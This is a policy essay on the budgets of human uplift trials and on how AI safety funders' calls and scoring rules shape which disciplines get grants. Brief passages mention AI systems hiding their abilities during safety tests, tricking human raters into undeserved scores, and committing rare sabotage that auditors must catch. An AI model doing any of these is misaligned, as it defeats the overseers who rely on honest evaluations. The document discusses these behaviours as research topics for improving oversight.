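The four-week chatbot experiment by Fang and colleagues is towards the cheaper end. The required daily chats add up to a little over two hours per person, so paying all 981 participants $12 an hour for them would cost roughly $27,000. This is an estimate from the study's design, not its actual budget, and it excludes time spent on questionnaires. Many of the questions psychologists ask about ordinary users could be studied on similar budgets.

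### A $1.9 million trial in a biology laboratory

The most expensive human study with a published price is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an uplift study of novices in a laboratory. It recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence but used harmless materials.

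In a post for METR (2026) about the trial's lessons, one of the people who ran it put the cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, so each participant's hour in the laboratory cost about $84. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, their pay would have come to around $450,000, about a quarter of the total. Even at twice that rate, it would have been less than half.

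The rest could have gone towards the facilities, equipment and staff that Hong and colleagues' design required. They needed a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous biological material, with separate rooms for the two groups. Participants used laptops that blocked messaging and, in the internet group, all known AI tools. A commercial ethics board approved the protocol, an outside statistician handled the randomisation, and two couriers carried samples to assessors so that the assessors wouldn't know which group had produced them. Staff from six technology companies also helped with design and operations, and the $1.9 million may not include their time.

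The trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. Of the people with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without. More of the model users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but that difference was not quite significant either. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

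A benchmark would have suggested more risk than the trial did. According to METR's post, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the trial, however, the novices struggled to get useful answers about cloning DNA, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, so its reassuring result is weak evidence about the risk from current ones.

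The $1.9 million trial by Hong and colleagues had less statistical power than planned. They had expected success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90 per cent power in a one-sided test. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, with the usual 80 per cent power and a two-sided 5 per cent test, would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

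A study with four times as many participants does not necessarily cost four times as much. According to METR's post, most of the costs were fixed, and giving participants another model would be easy once a team had recruited them. This is true if the question is what people can do with any available model, but measuring the effect of a particular model still requires a separate group, and so more people.

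The post also argues that talent is a bigger barrier to such trials than money, because this one took four people more than a year. Its author had an interest in recruiting staff for Active Site, which ran the trial, but the claim is plausible and consistent with Bo and colleagues' survey, in which researchers rated time as a bigger obstacle than funding. For a funder, though, talent and money are hard to separate. Four people's salaries for a year are a large expense, and an organisation can keep an experienced team together only if it can pay them between trials.

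### Expensive developers and cheap conversations

METR's trials with software developers involved fewer people, paid at much higher rates. The first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025), recruited 16 developers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own projects. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use, and took 19 per cent longer when it was allowed. The developers earned $150 an hour and were supposed to pick tasks that would take an hour or two, so their pay probably totalled between $37,000 and $74,000.

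For the second trial, which began in August 2025, METR recruited 57 developers, collected more than 800 tasks, and cut the pay to $50 an hour. If these tasks took about as long as those in the first trial, METR paid developers between $40,000 and $80,000 in total, a similar amount to the first trial for over three times as many tasks. At the old rate, it would have paid $120,000 to $240,000.

METR considers the new results unreliable. Among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.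 METR thinks the main cause of this reluctance was that developers had come to expect more from AI, and that the lower pay probably contributed. It is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

Experiments on political persuasion, by contrast, tend to need many participants but pay each one little. Someone can rate a political statement, discuss it with a chatbot and rate it again in well under an hour. But the effects are often small, and researchers may want to compare many models or styles of argument. To detect an effect of d = 0.1, they need 1,570 people per group. At $6 per person, two groups cost about $19,000 and ten groups cost about $94,000. A persuasion experiment with over 15,000 participants could therefore cost less in participant payments than an experiment that employs 50 specialists for 20 hours each.

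Companies can make some human studies cheaper still. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that developers often release a product in stages because they cannot give it to everyone at once. If the order is effectively random, researchers can compare people who have the product with people who are still waiting, without recruiting anyone. The researchers would need the company's cooperation, and the company would decide which products they could study.

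### Small samples and changing models

Most uplift studies are much smaller than a persuasion experiment. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Only three had more than 1,000. A study of the median size, split into two groups of 55, has 80 per cent power to detect an effect of about d = 0.53, so a typical study in this collection could easily miss a small or moderate effect.

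Studies of weapons risks are often smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including an OpenAI experiment with 50 experts and 50 students, an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people, and a pilot with two groups of five. Small samples are enough when an effect is very large. In a 2026 study from the same list, 57 novices did biological tasks on a computer, and access to language models made their answers about four times as accurate. The study also needed no laboratory, but this meant it could not show whether the novices would have succeeded in one.

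In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state what a small study lacks the power to show. A finding of "no significant uplift" from eight people is weak evidence of safety. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) reject statistical power as a goal. After trying out a protocol on volunteers, they concluded that an uplift study should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. Such a study is a good use of a small budget and could reveal why novices fail, but a regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold would still want to know how many more novices succeed with AI.

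Paskov and colleagues found several other difficulties that raise the cost of uplift studies or reduce what the money buys:

- Specialists are expensive, so researchers substitute people who are easier to recruit. One expert studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much, and nobody can recruit actual terrorists for a study of weapons.
- Participants without AI may use it secretly or get help from those who have it. Teams respond with restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules, which they have to set up and monitor.
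- Companies can change a model during the study. One expert's team lost access to an earlier version and found that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. Hong and colleagues let their participants use new models as they came out, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set.
- Reviewers may ask how a newer model would do, and answering them means recruiting more participants.

Shared methods could reduce these costs. Paskov and colleagues report that teams repeatedly reinvent their procedures, and some interviewees want common libraries of tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes 33 guidelines, with instructions for applying them. Adopting such guidelines could save a new team months of design work, though following all of them might be expensive for a small project. Half of the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed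 had a social scientist on the team, and three-quarters had an expert in the subject being tested, such as biology. Psychologists and economists who already run trials could bring some of the missing experience.

### When computational work is expensive

Building a benchmark can cost as much as running a trial. METR's post estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory virology, cost $0.4 million. It puts LAB-Bench, which covers biological research, at $2.9 million, which is $1 million more than the trial of 153 novices cost. The student's estimate of under $1,000 per paper is possible partly because others have already paid for the benchmarks. If a hundred research teams used a $2.9 million benchmark, its cost would work out to $29,000 per team, none of which would appear in their budgets.

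Sharing a benchmark saves money, but only while the benchmark remains informative. According to METR's post, models tend to surpass experts on new biology benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer helps to rule out danger. Replacing the questions every year or two would bring the annual cost closer to that of regular trials.

Running a benchmark is cheap when the answers are short. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). A test with 10,000 conversations of 12,000 tokens each would cost $600. Tests of AI agents, which work through long tasks with many steps, can use far more tokens. If each attempt takes 10 million tokens, then 200 tasks with five attempts each cost $50,000 for one model, and comparing ten models costs $500,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a computational study may need more than a small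 grant. Training new models can cost even more, depending on their size.

A funder cannot infer a proposal's cost from its method. An experiment with members of the public may be cheaper than an evaluation of agents, and an interview study may be cheaper than either. Human research is expensive when it needs people who are hard to find, long participation or special facilities, and uplift studies on weapons often need at least two of these.

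### Simulated participants

At the same invented price per token, simulating 786 participants with a language model, using 2,000 tokens each, would cost about $8, compared with $4,700 for the human sample. Simulated participants also need no recruitment or fraud checks, and researchers can use them to test every new model on the day it comes out.

The low price of simulated participants makes it easy to reduce random error by adding more of them, but this does not reduce systematic error. In Wang and Hu's audit, the best simulated users differed from real people by an average of 22.5 percentage points, and a million more simulated answers would not have closed that gap. A random sample of 20 real people answering a yes-or-no question would fall within about 22 points of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, and would cost $120 at $6 per person.

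Simulated participants may be especially poor substitutes in uplift studies, where the aim is to find out what people fail to do. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40 per cent of the participants with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work, though one might have helped a model diagnose a problem. In the computer-based study of 57 novices, models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. A language model playing a novice would have to reproduce such failures reliably, and it could not attempt laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

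AI agents may be more useful before an experiment than instead of one. An expert from an AI company suggested to Paskov and colleagues that agents could take part in pilot studies, where they might expose a confusing task or an unintended shortcut before researchers pay any human participants. Paskov and colleagues advise careful checks and treat agents as an addition to human participants, not a replacement. Unrealistic assumptions in a pilot can also lead to expensive mistakes. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size partly from pilot simulations that made the tasks look much easier than they were. Piloting with agents that are better at biology than novices could make this error worse.

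A project that uses simulated participants for its results still needs a budget to check them against a human sample, and to check again when the questions or models change.

### What fits under an award ceiling

Many calls limit how much an applicant may request. Given the budgets above, a hypothetical $50,000 limit would cover the benchmark study, the online experiment or a modest interview study, while a $250,000 limit would not cover the abandoned neuroscience study. A $1 million limit would cover the specialist experiment twice, but only about half of the biology trial, which drew on grants from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies), Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

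An applicant whose study costs too much can ask for less, but is then likely to recruit fewer participants. In the invented budget for specialists, staff and equipment cost $154,000 however many people the researchers recruit. Under a $250,000 ceiling, $96,000 would remain for pay and recruitment, enough for 30 specialists at $3,200 each. With 15 in each group, the experiment would have 80 per cent power only for an effect of about one standard deviation or more, which is very large. The applicant could instead switch to students, shorten the sessions or study something else. A funder that wants evidence about specialists would do better to raise the ceiling for such studies, or split the cost with other funders, than to pay for a trial that is unlikely to detect a smaller effect.

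## How calls for proposals influence which disciplines apply

The terms of a call for proposals can rule out a study before anyone reviews it. These terms include the award ceiling, the topics and examples, the eligibility rules, the costs a grant will cover, any non-cash support, and the timetable. Few of them name a discipline, but they make applying easier for some researchers than for others.

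### Topics and examples

In 2023 OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for "technical research" on keeping superhuman AI systems aligned and safe. The programme listed interpretability, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation (how a strong model behaves after a weaker supervisor has trained it). OpenAI wrote for "the ML research community" and described alignment on the application page as "a solvable machine learning problem". It also advised applicants to explain why their plans mattered for the alignment of artificial general intelligence. None of this barred sociologists, and OpenAI welcomed people new to alignment, but a sociologist would have had to fit her work into a list written for machine learning researchers.

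Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, went into far more detail in its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, through which it expected to spend about $40 million. It described 21 research areas, starred eight favourites and marked three that would face a high bar. One of those three was conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, probably the area that best suited philosophers. The only area with "psychology" in its name was about the psychology of language models. Another concerned people at least indirectly, because it covered how AI systems might trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas but gave priority to work inside them. It also warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its main concern, that systems near or above human level could pursue goals nobody gave them.

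Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took applications in 2024 for its Systemic AI Safety Grants, which were for protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI. Work on the models themselves was out of scope. AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to explain the difference. Training a model to be more factual would not qualify, but a project would qualify if it looked for ways to help people trust legitimate content, however unreliable AI outputs are. AISI also suggested studying how teaching should adapt to AI, how to retrain workers, and how existing power dynamics affect people's reliance on AI. Its first notice of the programme, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), invited researchers "in any field".

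Lists of topics partly reflect what the people who write them already know. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew, and said it was not meant to identify the objectively most important ones. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post introducing AISI's other large programme, acknowledges that many of its alignment questions are about scalable oversight and debate, and promises to cover other areas in the same detail. Such detail helps newcomers, who can build a proposal around a worked-out problem with references. If a call only says that all disciplines are welcome, they have to guess what the funder would consider relevant.

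### Who may apply, and for how much

A funder that wants applicants from a particular discipline can reserve money for them. In October 2025 the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, opened a call for social scientists and humanities scholars with faculty posts at Canadian universities. Its priority areas included AI alignment, synthetic content, the design of safer systems, real-world impacts and the governance of risk.

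The calls aimed most clearly at social scientists offered the smallest grants. CIFAR offered up to $70,000 a year for up to two years, and AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) set a limit of £200,000. OpenAI offered up to $2 million, and Open Philanthropy typically up to $5 million. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's limit was $260,000, enough for the online experiment with 786 people, budgeted above at $43,200, but not for the $474,000 experiment with specialists. Only OpenAI's and Open Philanthropy's upper limits would have covered the $1.9 million biology trial.

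AISI intended its systemic grants as exploratory, with larger ones to follow, so their small size need not reflect a low opinion of social science. AISI's *Grants* page also gives a £200,000 limit for its Challenge Fund, which focused on security problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse. A small limit still affects disciplines differently, because a technical team that already has access to models can do a lot with £200,000, while a team that needs specialists has to shrink its sample.

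Minimum awards can also cause problems for researchers planning small projects. OpenAI's grants started at $100,000, more than twice the cost of the hypothetical online experiment, so a psychologist who wanted to run one cheap study would have had to plan several or add other work.

Rules about applicants' employers also matter. The lead applicant for a systemic grant had to work for an eligible organisation in Britain, though up to 30 per cent of the money could go to partners abroad. OpenAI accepted individual researchers. This suits people who need only a laptop and a model to test, but a person without an institution usually has no ethics committee to review research with human participants.

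### Costs and support in kind

AISI's Alignment Project has the most detailed cost rules. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* covers staff, materials and minor equipment, licences and access fees, travel, and overheads, and any other cost is ineligible. No category mentions participants' pay. Applicants can clearly budget for a licence to use an existing dataset of people's answers, but those who want to collect new answers have to work out where to put participants' pay.

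Some of the exclusions could also be awkward for a human study:

- Gifts are ineligible, which might worry researchers who usually thank participants with vouchers.
- AISI will not pay for training, so a machine learning team cannot charge the grant for learning how to run experiments on people.
- It will not pay for contingencies, such as money set aside for a second round of recruitment in case scammers spoil the first.

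AISI probably did not mean to exclude participants' pay, because it asked for trials with human participants elsewhere in the same programme. An applicant who knew the institute could have checked, but someone from another field reading the rules for the first time had more reason to think the funding was meant for other applicants.

Open Philanthropy's rules were more favourable on this point. It listed companies that generate "human data" among the research expenses it would cover, alongside computing and access to models. In machine learning, "human data" usually means ratings or examples that people produce for training, but its inclusion at least shows that paying people was a normal expense. However, Open Philanthropy limited overheads to 10 per cent of direct costs. On a $200,000 project, a university that normally adds 50 per cent would receive $20,000 for overheads instead of $100,000,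 unless it agreed to treat the grant as a gift. Human studies tend to depend on universities for ethics review, so a university's reluctance to accept these terms would hinder them more than technical work that can be done elsewhere.

The systemic grants normally paid 80 per cent of the full cost of subcontracted work. If researchers paid a survey company £50,000 to recruit and question participants, their institution would have to cover the remaining £10,000.

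In-kind support tends to favour computational studies. The Alignment Project offered free computing from Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI's $150,000 fellowship for graduate students set aside half for computing and research expenses. Free computing is very useful for training models but almost useless for conducting interviews. An equivalent for human studies would be a ready-made panel of participants or access to an ethics committee. The Alignment Project lists neither among its forms of support, although it does offer advice from expert researchers.

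### Deadlines and project length

The Alignment Project's first round was open for six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with one of AISI's research sponsors. AISI wanted successful projects to start within about two weeks of signing an agreement.

Six weeks is enough to describe an idea, since the first stage asked for only 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. Project length is a greater difficulty. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general, which also had other backers. The hypothetical online experiment takes six months including ethics review, so it would only just fit AISI's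 recommended length, and the specialist experiment, which takes twelve, would not. At AISI's webinar for applicants, one person complained that the start date left no time to recruit researchers and another asked whether funding would wait for ethics approval, but a team planning to run an existing benchmark has neither problem.

AISI also paid grants monthly in arrears, except in special cases. A university can pay participants before the grant money arrives, but a small non-profit may not be able to advance $300,000 for specialists.

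Open Philanthropy asked for a 300-word expression of interest, aimed to reply within two weeks, and encouraged people to submit one even if they were unsure whether they would accept a grant. This quick way to find out whether an idea is suitable probably helps outsiders more than established safety researchers, who can often ask somebody they know.

The table compares the main terms. "Permitted" means that a call's stated scope does not rule out a human study. The last column uses the budgets from the previous section.

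| Call | Award | Subject | Human study | Does participants' pay fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | $100,000 to $2 million | Alignment of superhuman AI | Permitted, most naturally in research on oversight | Yes, including specialists |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety (2025) | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | 21 technical areas | Permitted | Yes, including specialists |
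| AISI, Systemic AI Safety Grants (2024) | Up to £200,000 | Effects of AI on society and infrastructure | Permitted, and suited to many of the example topics | Yes for the public, but only for small groups of specialists |
| AISI, Alignment Project (2025) | £50,000 to £1 million | Alignment and control of AI | Invited, to test ways of supervising AI | Yes by size, but no cost category mentions it |
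| CIFAR, grants for social sciences and humanities (2025) | Up to $70,000 a year for two years | Social, ethical and governance questions | Permitted | Yes for interviews or the public, but only for small groups of specialists |

### Do calls about alignment discourage human studies?

None of the five calls excluded human studies as a method. But Bo and colleagues argue that a funder who frames a call around technical topics signals which methods it values, and so discourages human-centred proposals "before they are written". They give the Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project as examples.

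OpenAI's wording fits their description. The company asked for technical research, addressed machine learning researchers and described a machine learning problem. A psychologist could have applied under scalable oversight, which OpenAI explained as using AI to help humans evaluate the work of other AI systems. But she would have had to notice for herself that this is partly a question about human judgement.

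The Alignment Project is a much weaker example, because it has a research area devoted to cognitive science. AISI's *Cognitive Science* considers training a model on ratings from people who have less knowledge of the task than the model has. The raters' biases and lapses of attention can become faults in the model's behaviour. AISI asks whether the training would improve if raters' more confident judgements had more weight, several people pooled their ratings, or raters discussed an answer before scoring it. It also asks whether people know how long to spend on each decision, since the best policy is to decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or very hard.

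Other parts of this agenda explicitly call for experiments with people. In debate, a proposed oversight method, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges between them. Earlier experiments at OpenAI used human debaters and found that a dishonest debater could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. AISI wants researchers to test whether cross-examination fixes this, and to try a newer form of debate that had been worked out in theory but never tested. Where models are not yet good enough, it suggests using people in their place. It also wants trials of human auditors who look for rare acts of sabotage in a stream of mostly harmless work, where it is easy to lose attention.

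*The Alignment Project*, the front page of AISI's programme, offers funding to disciplines "from computer sciences to cognitive science". AISI later funded projects in cognitive science, so the word "alignment" did not put everyone off. CIFAR also lists alignment among its priorities, which further suggests that a call can include both alignment and social scientists.

These facts count against the claim that calls about alignment necessarily discourage human methods, but they do not show that the wording has no effect. Fewer cognitive scientists may have applied than would have under a different title, and sociologists or anthropologists may not have applied at all. Bo and colleagues have no data on who read the calls or who applied. A funder could test their claim quite cheaply by randomly splitting psychologists and sociologists into two groups and sending each group a different version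 of an invitation. One version would be headed "alignment" and the other "how people judge and supervise AI", with the same topics, money and deadline. The funder would then count the applications from each group.

### Testing oversight and studying harm

The Alignment Project's human experiments differ in purpose from most sociotechnical research. They study whether people can supervise AI, and the result that matters is how the model behaves. The four-week chatbot experiment by Fang and colleagues instead focused on what happened to the participants.

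Over-reliance appears in both of AISI's programmes and shows how they differ. For the Alignment Project, AISI asks whether raters with AI help follow it slavishly or ignore it, instead of making the best use of it. An experimenter might give 200 people an AI assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time and count how often they accept its mistakes. If they accept too many, the result is a badly trained model.

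For the systemic grants, AISI asked how to classify and monitor reliance on AI for legal and medical information. If they accept a wrong answer, a patient could take the wrong treatment or a tenant could miss a court deadline. A researcher would need to know who uses these tools, whether they can reach a doctor or lawyer, and what they do after reading the answer. The 200-person experiment might help explain why people believe AI answers that sound confident, but it could not show how many of them are harmed.

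The two purposes also suit different disciplines. Psychologists who study decisions, attention or group judgement can adapt experiments they already know how to run by changing the task. The Alignment Project has less to offer a clinical psychologist interested in dependence or an ethnographer interested in hospitals, because its scope is misaligned AI. AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes in-scope projects as those that either stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions or design systems that do not attempt them. Research on a chatbot that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it would be hard to fit into either category.

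The Alignment Project funds research on people, but only on a fairly narrow set of questions about them. Bo and colleagues' complaint is therefore stronger when applied to research topics than to methods.

Some studies might also not clearly qualify for either programme. Suppose a team wants to train a model not to profess affection and then test whether its users become less dependent. This would connect a model's behaviour to an effect on people, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend. A systemic grant might not cover the study because it starts by changing a model, and the Alignment Project might not cover it because emotional dependence is not the sort of danger that programme was set up to prevent. AISI encouraged uncertain applicants to the Alignment Project to apply anyway, so the team might have succeeded, but it would have started at a disadvantage in both programmes.

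### The dispute over scope

Critics have objected to the technical agenda as well as to the wording of calls. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an article in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI. They also noted that big companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

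Irving and Askell (2019) had already argued from within technical safety that the field needed social scientists. They reasoned that any alignment method that relies on human judgement will work only as well as the humans do, and that experts on people are better placed than machine learning researchers to study this. AISI names their paper, which was about debate, as the inspiration for its questions on human error.

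Both papers argue for more social science, but in different roles. Irving and Askell want social scientists to help solve a problem that alignment researchers have already defined. Lazar and Nelson consider that definition part of what has gone wrong. A funder could follow Irving and Askell's advice completely without addressing Lazar and Nelson's objection, and the Alignment Project comes close to doing that.

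The strongest reason for a technical scope is the scale of the possible harm. Open Philanthropy wrote that AI could go far beyond human abilities, perhaps with the help of AI systems that do research, and that avoiding undesired behaviour would then become a matter of survival. If a model can hide its abilities during a safety test, researchers need a way to look inside it or detect the concealment, because studying its users will not reveal it.

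Lazar and Nelson's supporters can accept this and still reply that it leaves out most of what happens next. A company has to run the test, believe a bad result and delay a profitable product, and governments have to notice if it does none of these things. These are questions about institutions, and they apply to catastrophes as much as to biased hiring software. I think this reply shows that catastrophic risk is not a purely technical subject, but it does not support the word "only" in Lazar and Nelson's claim, because a well-run company with no method of detecting deception would still be in trouble.

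Funders can also argue from neglectedness, the idea that money does most good where few others are spending it. Social scientists can apply to research councils and general foundations, while few funders will pay for work on deception by future models. Within safety research, however, human research looks neglected, since Silva and Oduro found human studies in only about 24 of 2,182 safety papers. The funder's best answer is that a shortage of studies does not guarantee good proposals, and some of Bo and colleagues' interviewees were scathing about the existing studies.

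A related defence is that no single call has to cover everything. Open Philanthropy referred people whose ideas did not fit its call to its other calls, on AI governance and capability evaluations, and listed outside programmes run by AISI, Schmidt Sciences (another philanthropy) and others. A specialised call is easier to write and assess, and applicants waste less time on it.

This works only if the alternatives are open and have enough money. Open Philanthropy's list included the Systemic AI Safety Grants, but AISI had planned to tell first-phase applicants by mid-December 2024 whether they had passed the initial sift, months before Open Philanthropy's own deadline in April 2025. AISI expected to make around 20 systemic grants of up to £200,000, or about £4 million at most, whereas the Alignment Project began with £15 million.

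Broad calls also have drawbacks. AISI expected the breadth of the subject and the eligibility rules to attract so many applications for the systemic grants that it reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random. A sociologist who would never have applied to a narrower programme gets a chance, but she may spend weeks on a proposal that is then rejected at random.

Funders could remove some of the obstacles while keeping a technical scope. AISI could add participants' pay to its list of eligible costs and allow extra months for projects that need ethics approval. Open Philanthropy's area on AI systems that trick human raters could include an example experiment with real raters. Changes like these would help the psychologists Irving and Askell had in mind, but researchers who study loneliness or hospital work would still need a funder that counts those subjects as safety.

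## Who chooses the grants at AI safety funders

A psychologist's chances of getting a grant depend on who reads her proposal and how the funder combines the readers' opinions. At some AI safety funders a staff member decides, and at others a small committee averages its scores. One fund lets several people each direct part of the money, and some programmes use a panel of outside experts.

These procedures can treat the same proposal very differently when its readers disagree. For example, four people might read a plan for an experiment on whether chatbot users become emotionally dependent. Two have run similar experiments, think the plan is excellent, and score it 5 and 4 on a scale from -5 to +5. The other two work on machine learning, cannot tell whether the design is good, and see no particular reason to fund it, so they each score it 0.

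### Programme officers

In the simplest version of the staff model, a programme officer reads the proposal, asks for advice where she needs it, and recommends for or against a grant. Coefficient Giving employs programme staff to handle its AI safety grants. Whether the dependence experiment was recommended would depend mostly on which of the four readers was the officer. Either experimenter would probably recommend it, but a machine learning researcher would first have to realise that she needed an outside opinion, find someone to give it, and trust what she heard.

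The newer Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in 2026, has been more open about its staff. EA Funds manages donations for supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The fund's full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously ran another foundation's AI grants and worked on AI in venture capital and finance. EA Funds also advertised for an associate programme officer, asking above all for initiative and knowledge of the AI field. It announced no scoring rule for grants. Most of the fund's grants will be below $150,000, which is enough for a cheap online experiment but not for one that employs many specialists.

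Full-time staff have time to review many small applications, but they may know little about any one kind of research. The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund makes this argument in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He writes that grantmakers without years of earlier experience in an area find it hard to build conviction in ideas that others overlook or consider "low status". Some of the students Bo and colleagues interviewed described human studies in similar terms.

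His fund's solution was to rely on part-time grantmakers who mainly did the kind of work they wanted to support. His examples of that work are running organisations, building up the field, technical safety research and AI policy. These grantmakers would help the dependence experiment only if some of them studied people. If a fund recruits reviewers from the kinds of work it already supports, and that work rarely involves human participants, it will probably have few reviewers who can judge a human study.

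### Committees that average their scores

The best-documented committee procedure belongs to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, it works like this:

1. The fund assigns each application to one manager, called the principal investigator, who writes an assessment and gives a score from -5 to +5.
2. Other managers may then read the application and the assessment, and add their own scores.
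3. The application passes if the average exceeds a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3".
4. Other reviewers check matters outside the managers' expertise, such as charity law. Almost every application that has reached this stage passes.

The four imaginary scores average 2.25, so the dependence experiment fails at a threshold of 2.5. Both experimenters wanted to fund it, and the machine learning researchers didn't oppose it, but their unfamiliarity with the method was enough to block it. It would still have failed if the experimenters had each given it 5, because the average would have been exactly 2.5 and must be higher than that to pass.

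More generally, suppose that a share *p* of the scorers give a proposal the score *s*, and everyone else gives it 0. The average is *p* × *s*, so the proposal passes a threshold *t* only if

p > t / s

The highest possible score is 5, so at a threshold of 2.5, more than half of the scorers must give a 5. At a threshold of 3, more than 60 per cent must do so.

The Long-Term Future Fund used the same rule. Its threshold varied between 2.0 and 2.5 for some years, but *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* reports that it had risen to 2.9. The dependence experiment would have passed at 2.0. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, describes a committee of five in 2020, with about 50 applications in each of three rounds a year. On a committee of that size, a proposal that two members scored 0 would need a 5 from each of the other three to pass 2.9, assuming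 whole-number scores. The fund is now closing, so its rule matters mainly for grants already made.

The result depends heavily on how reviewers score methods they do not know. Both funds made the extra scores optional. If the two machine learning researchers had left the form blank instead of writing 0, the average would have been 4.5 and the experiment would have passed easily. A fund could remove much of the problem by telling its managers to abstain when they cannot judge a method. It could also ask managers to record their confidence, then give less weight to the scores they were unsure about.

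The order of scoring also matters, because the ARM Fund's managers see the principal investigator's assessment before they give their own scores. If an experimenter writes a persuasive assessment, one of the machine learning researchers might raise their score from 0 to 2, bringing the average to 2.75. If a machine learning researcher writes it and admits to being unsure, the others may never look closely at the design.

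Averaging the managers' scores can hurt any proposal that divides a committee, including an obscure mathematical one. Human studies are at a particular disadvantage only if fewer of the managers understand them. The rule is also useful because it stops one enthusiast from spending the fund's money on a bad idea. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund worries that some grants could do harm, such as by speeding up AI development, and a reviewer from outside the applicant's field may notice a danger that specialists have learned to ignore.

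Some of the fund's other principles could favour an unfamiliar study. It welcomes applicants with no previous experience in AI safety if there are other signs that they will do good work. It will risk failure for a large possible benefit, and it values grants that teach grantmakers about a new area. Its managers cite Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety, which they first supported through the Long-Term Future Fund when other funders were sceptical. The first good experiment on emotional dependence could have a similar value. But managers' scores are averaged, so a high score from one manager who applies these principles has a limited effect.

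### Recommenders who each direct some of the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. It chooses them through the S-Process, short for "simulation process", which gives individual enthusiasts much more power.

To be evaluated, an application usually needs a Speculation Grant, a small early award from one of several "speculators" chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. Recommenders, the main group of evaluators, can advance an application without one but rarely do. Over 95 per cent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, but that figure excludes most of the applications that no speculator wanted to support, so it is not the pass rate for this stage. SFF has no specialist speculators, so a sociologist may have to convince a generalist before anyone with relevant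 expertise looks at her work.

For the main 2026 round, SFF planned to have six recommenders on a general track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness. Recommenders must skim every application that received a Speculation Grant, but they can choose which to study in detail. Each recommender then estimates how much good additional money would do for each project, which usually declines as the project receives more funding. They then discuss and revise these estimates.

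A program then turns these estimates into grant amounts. It takes turns allocating funds for each recommender, according to that person's priorities (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

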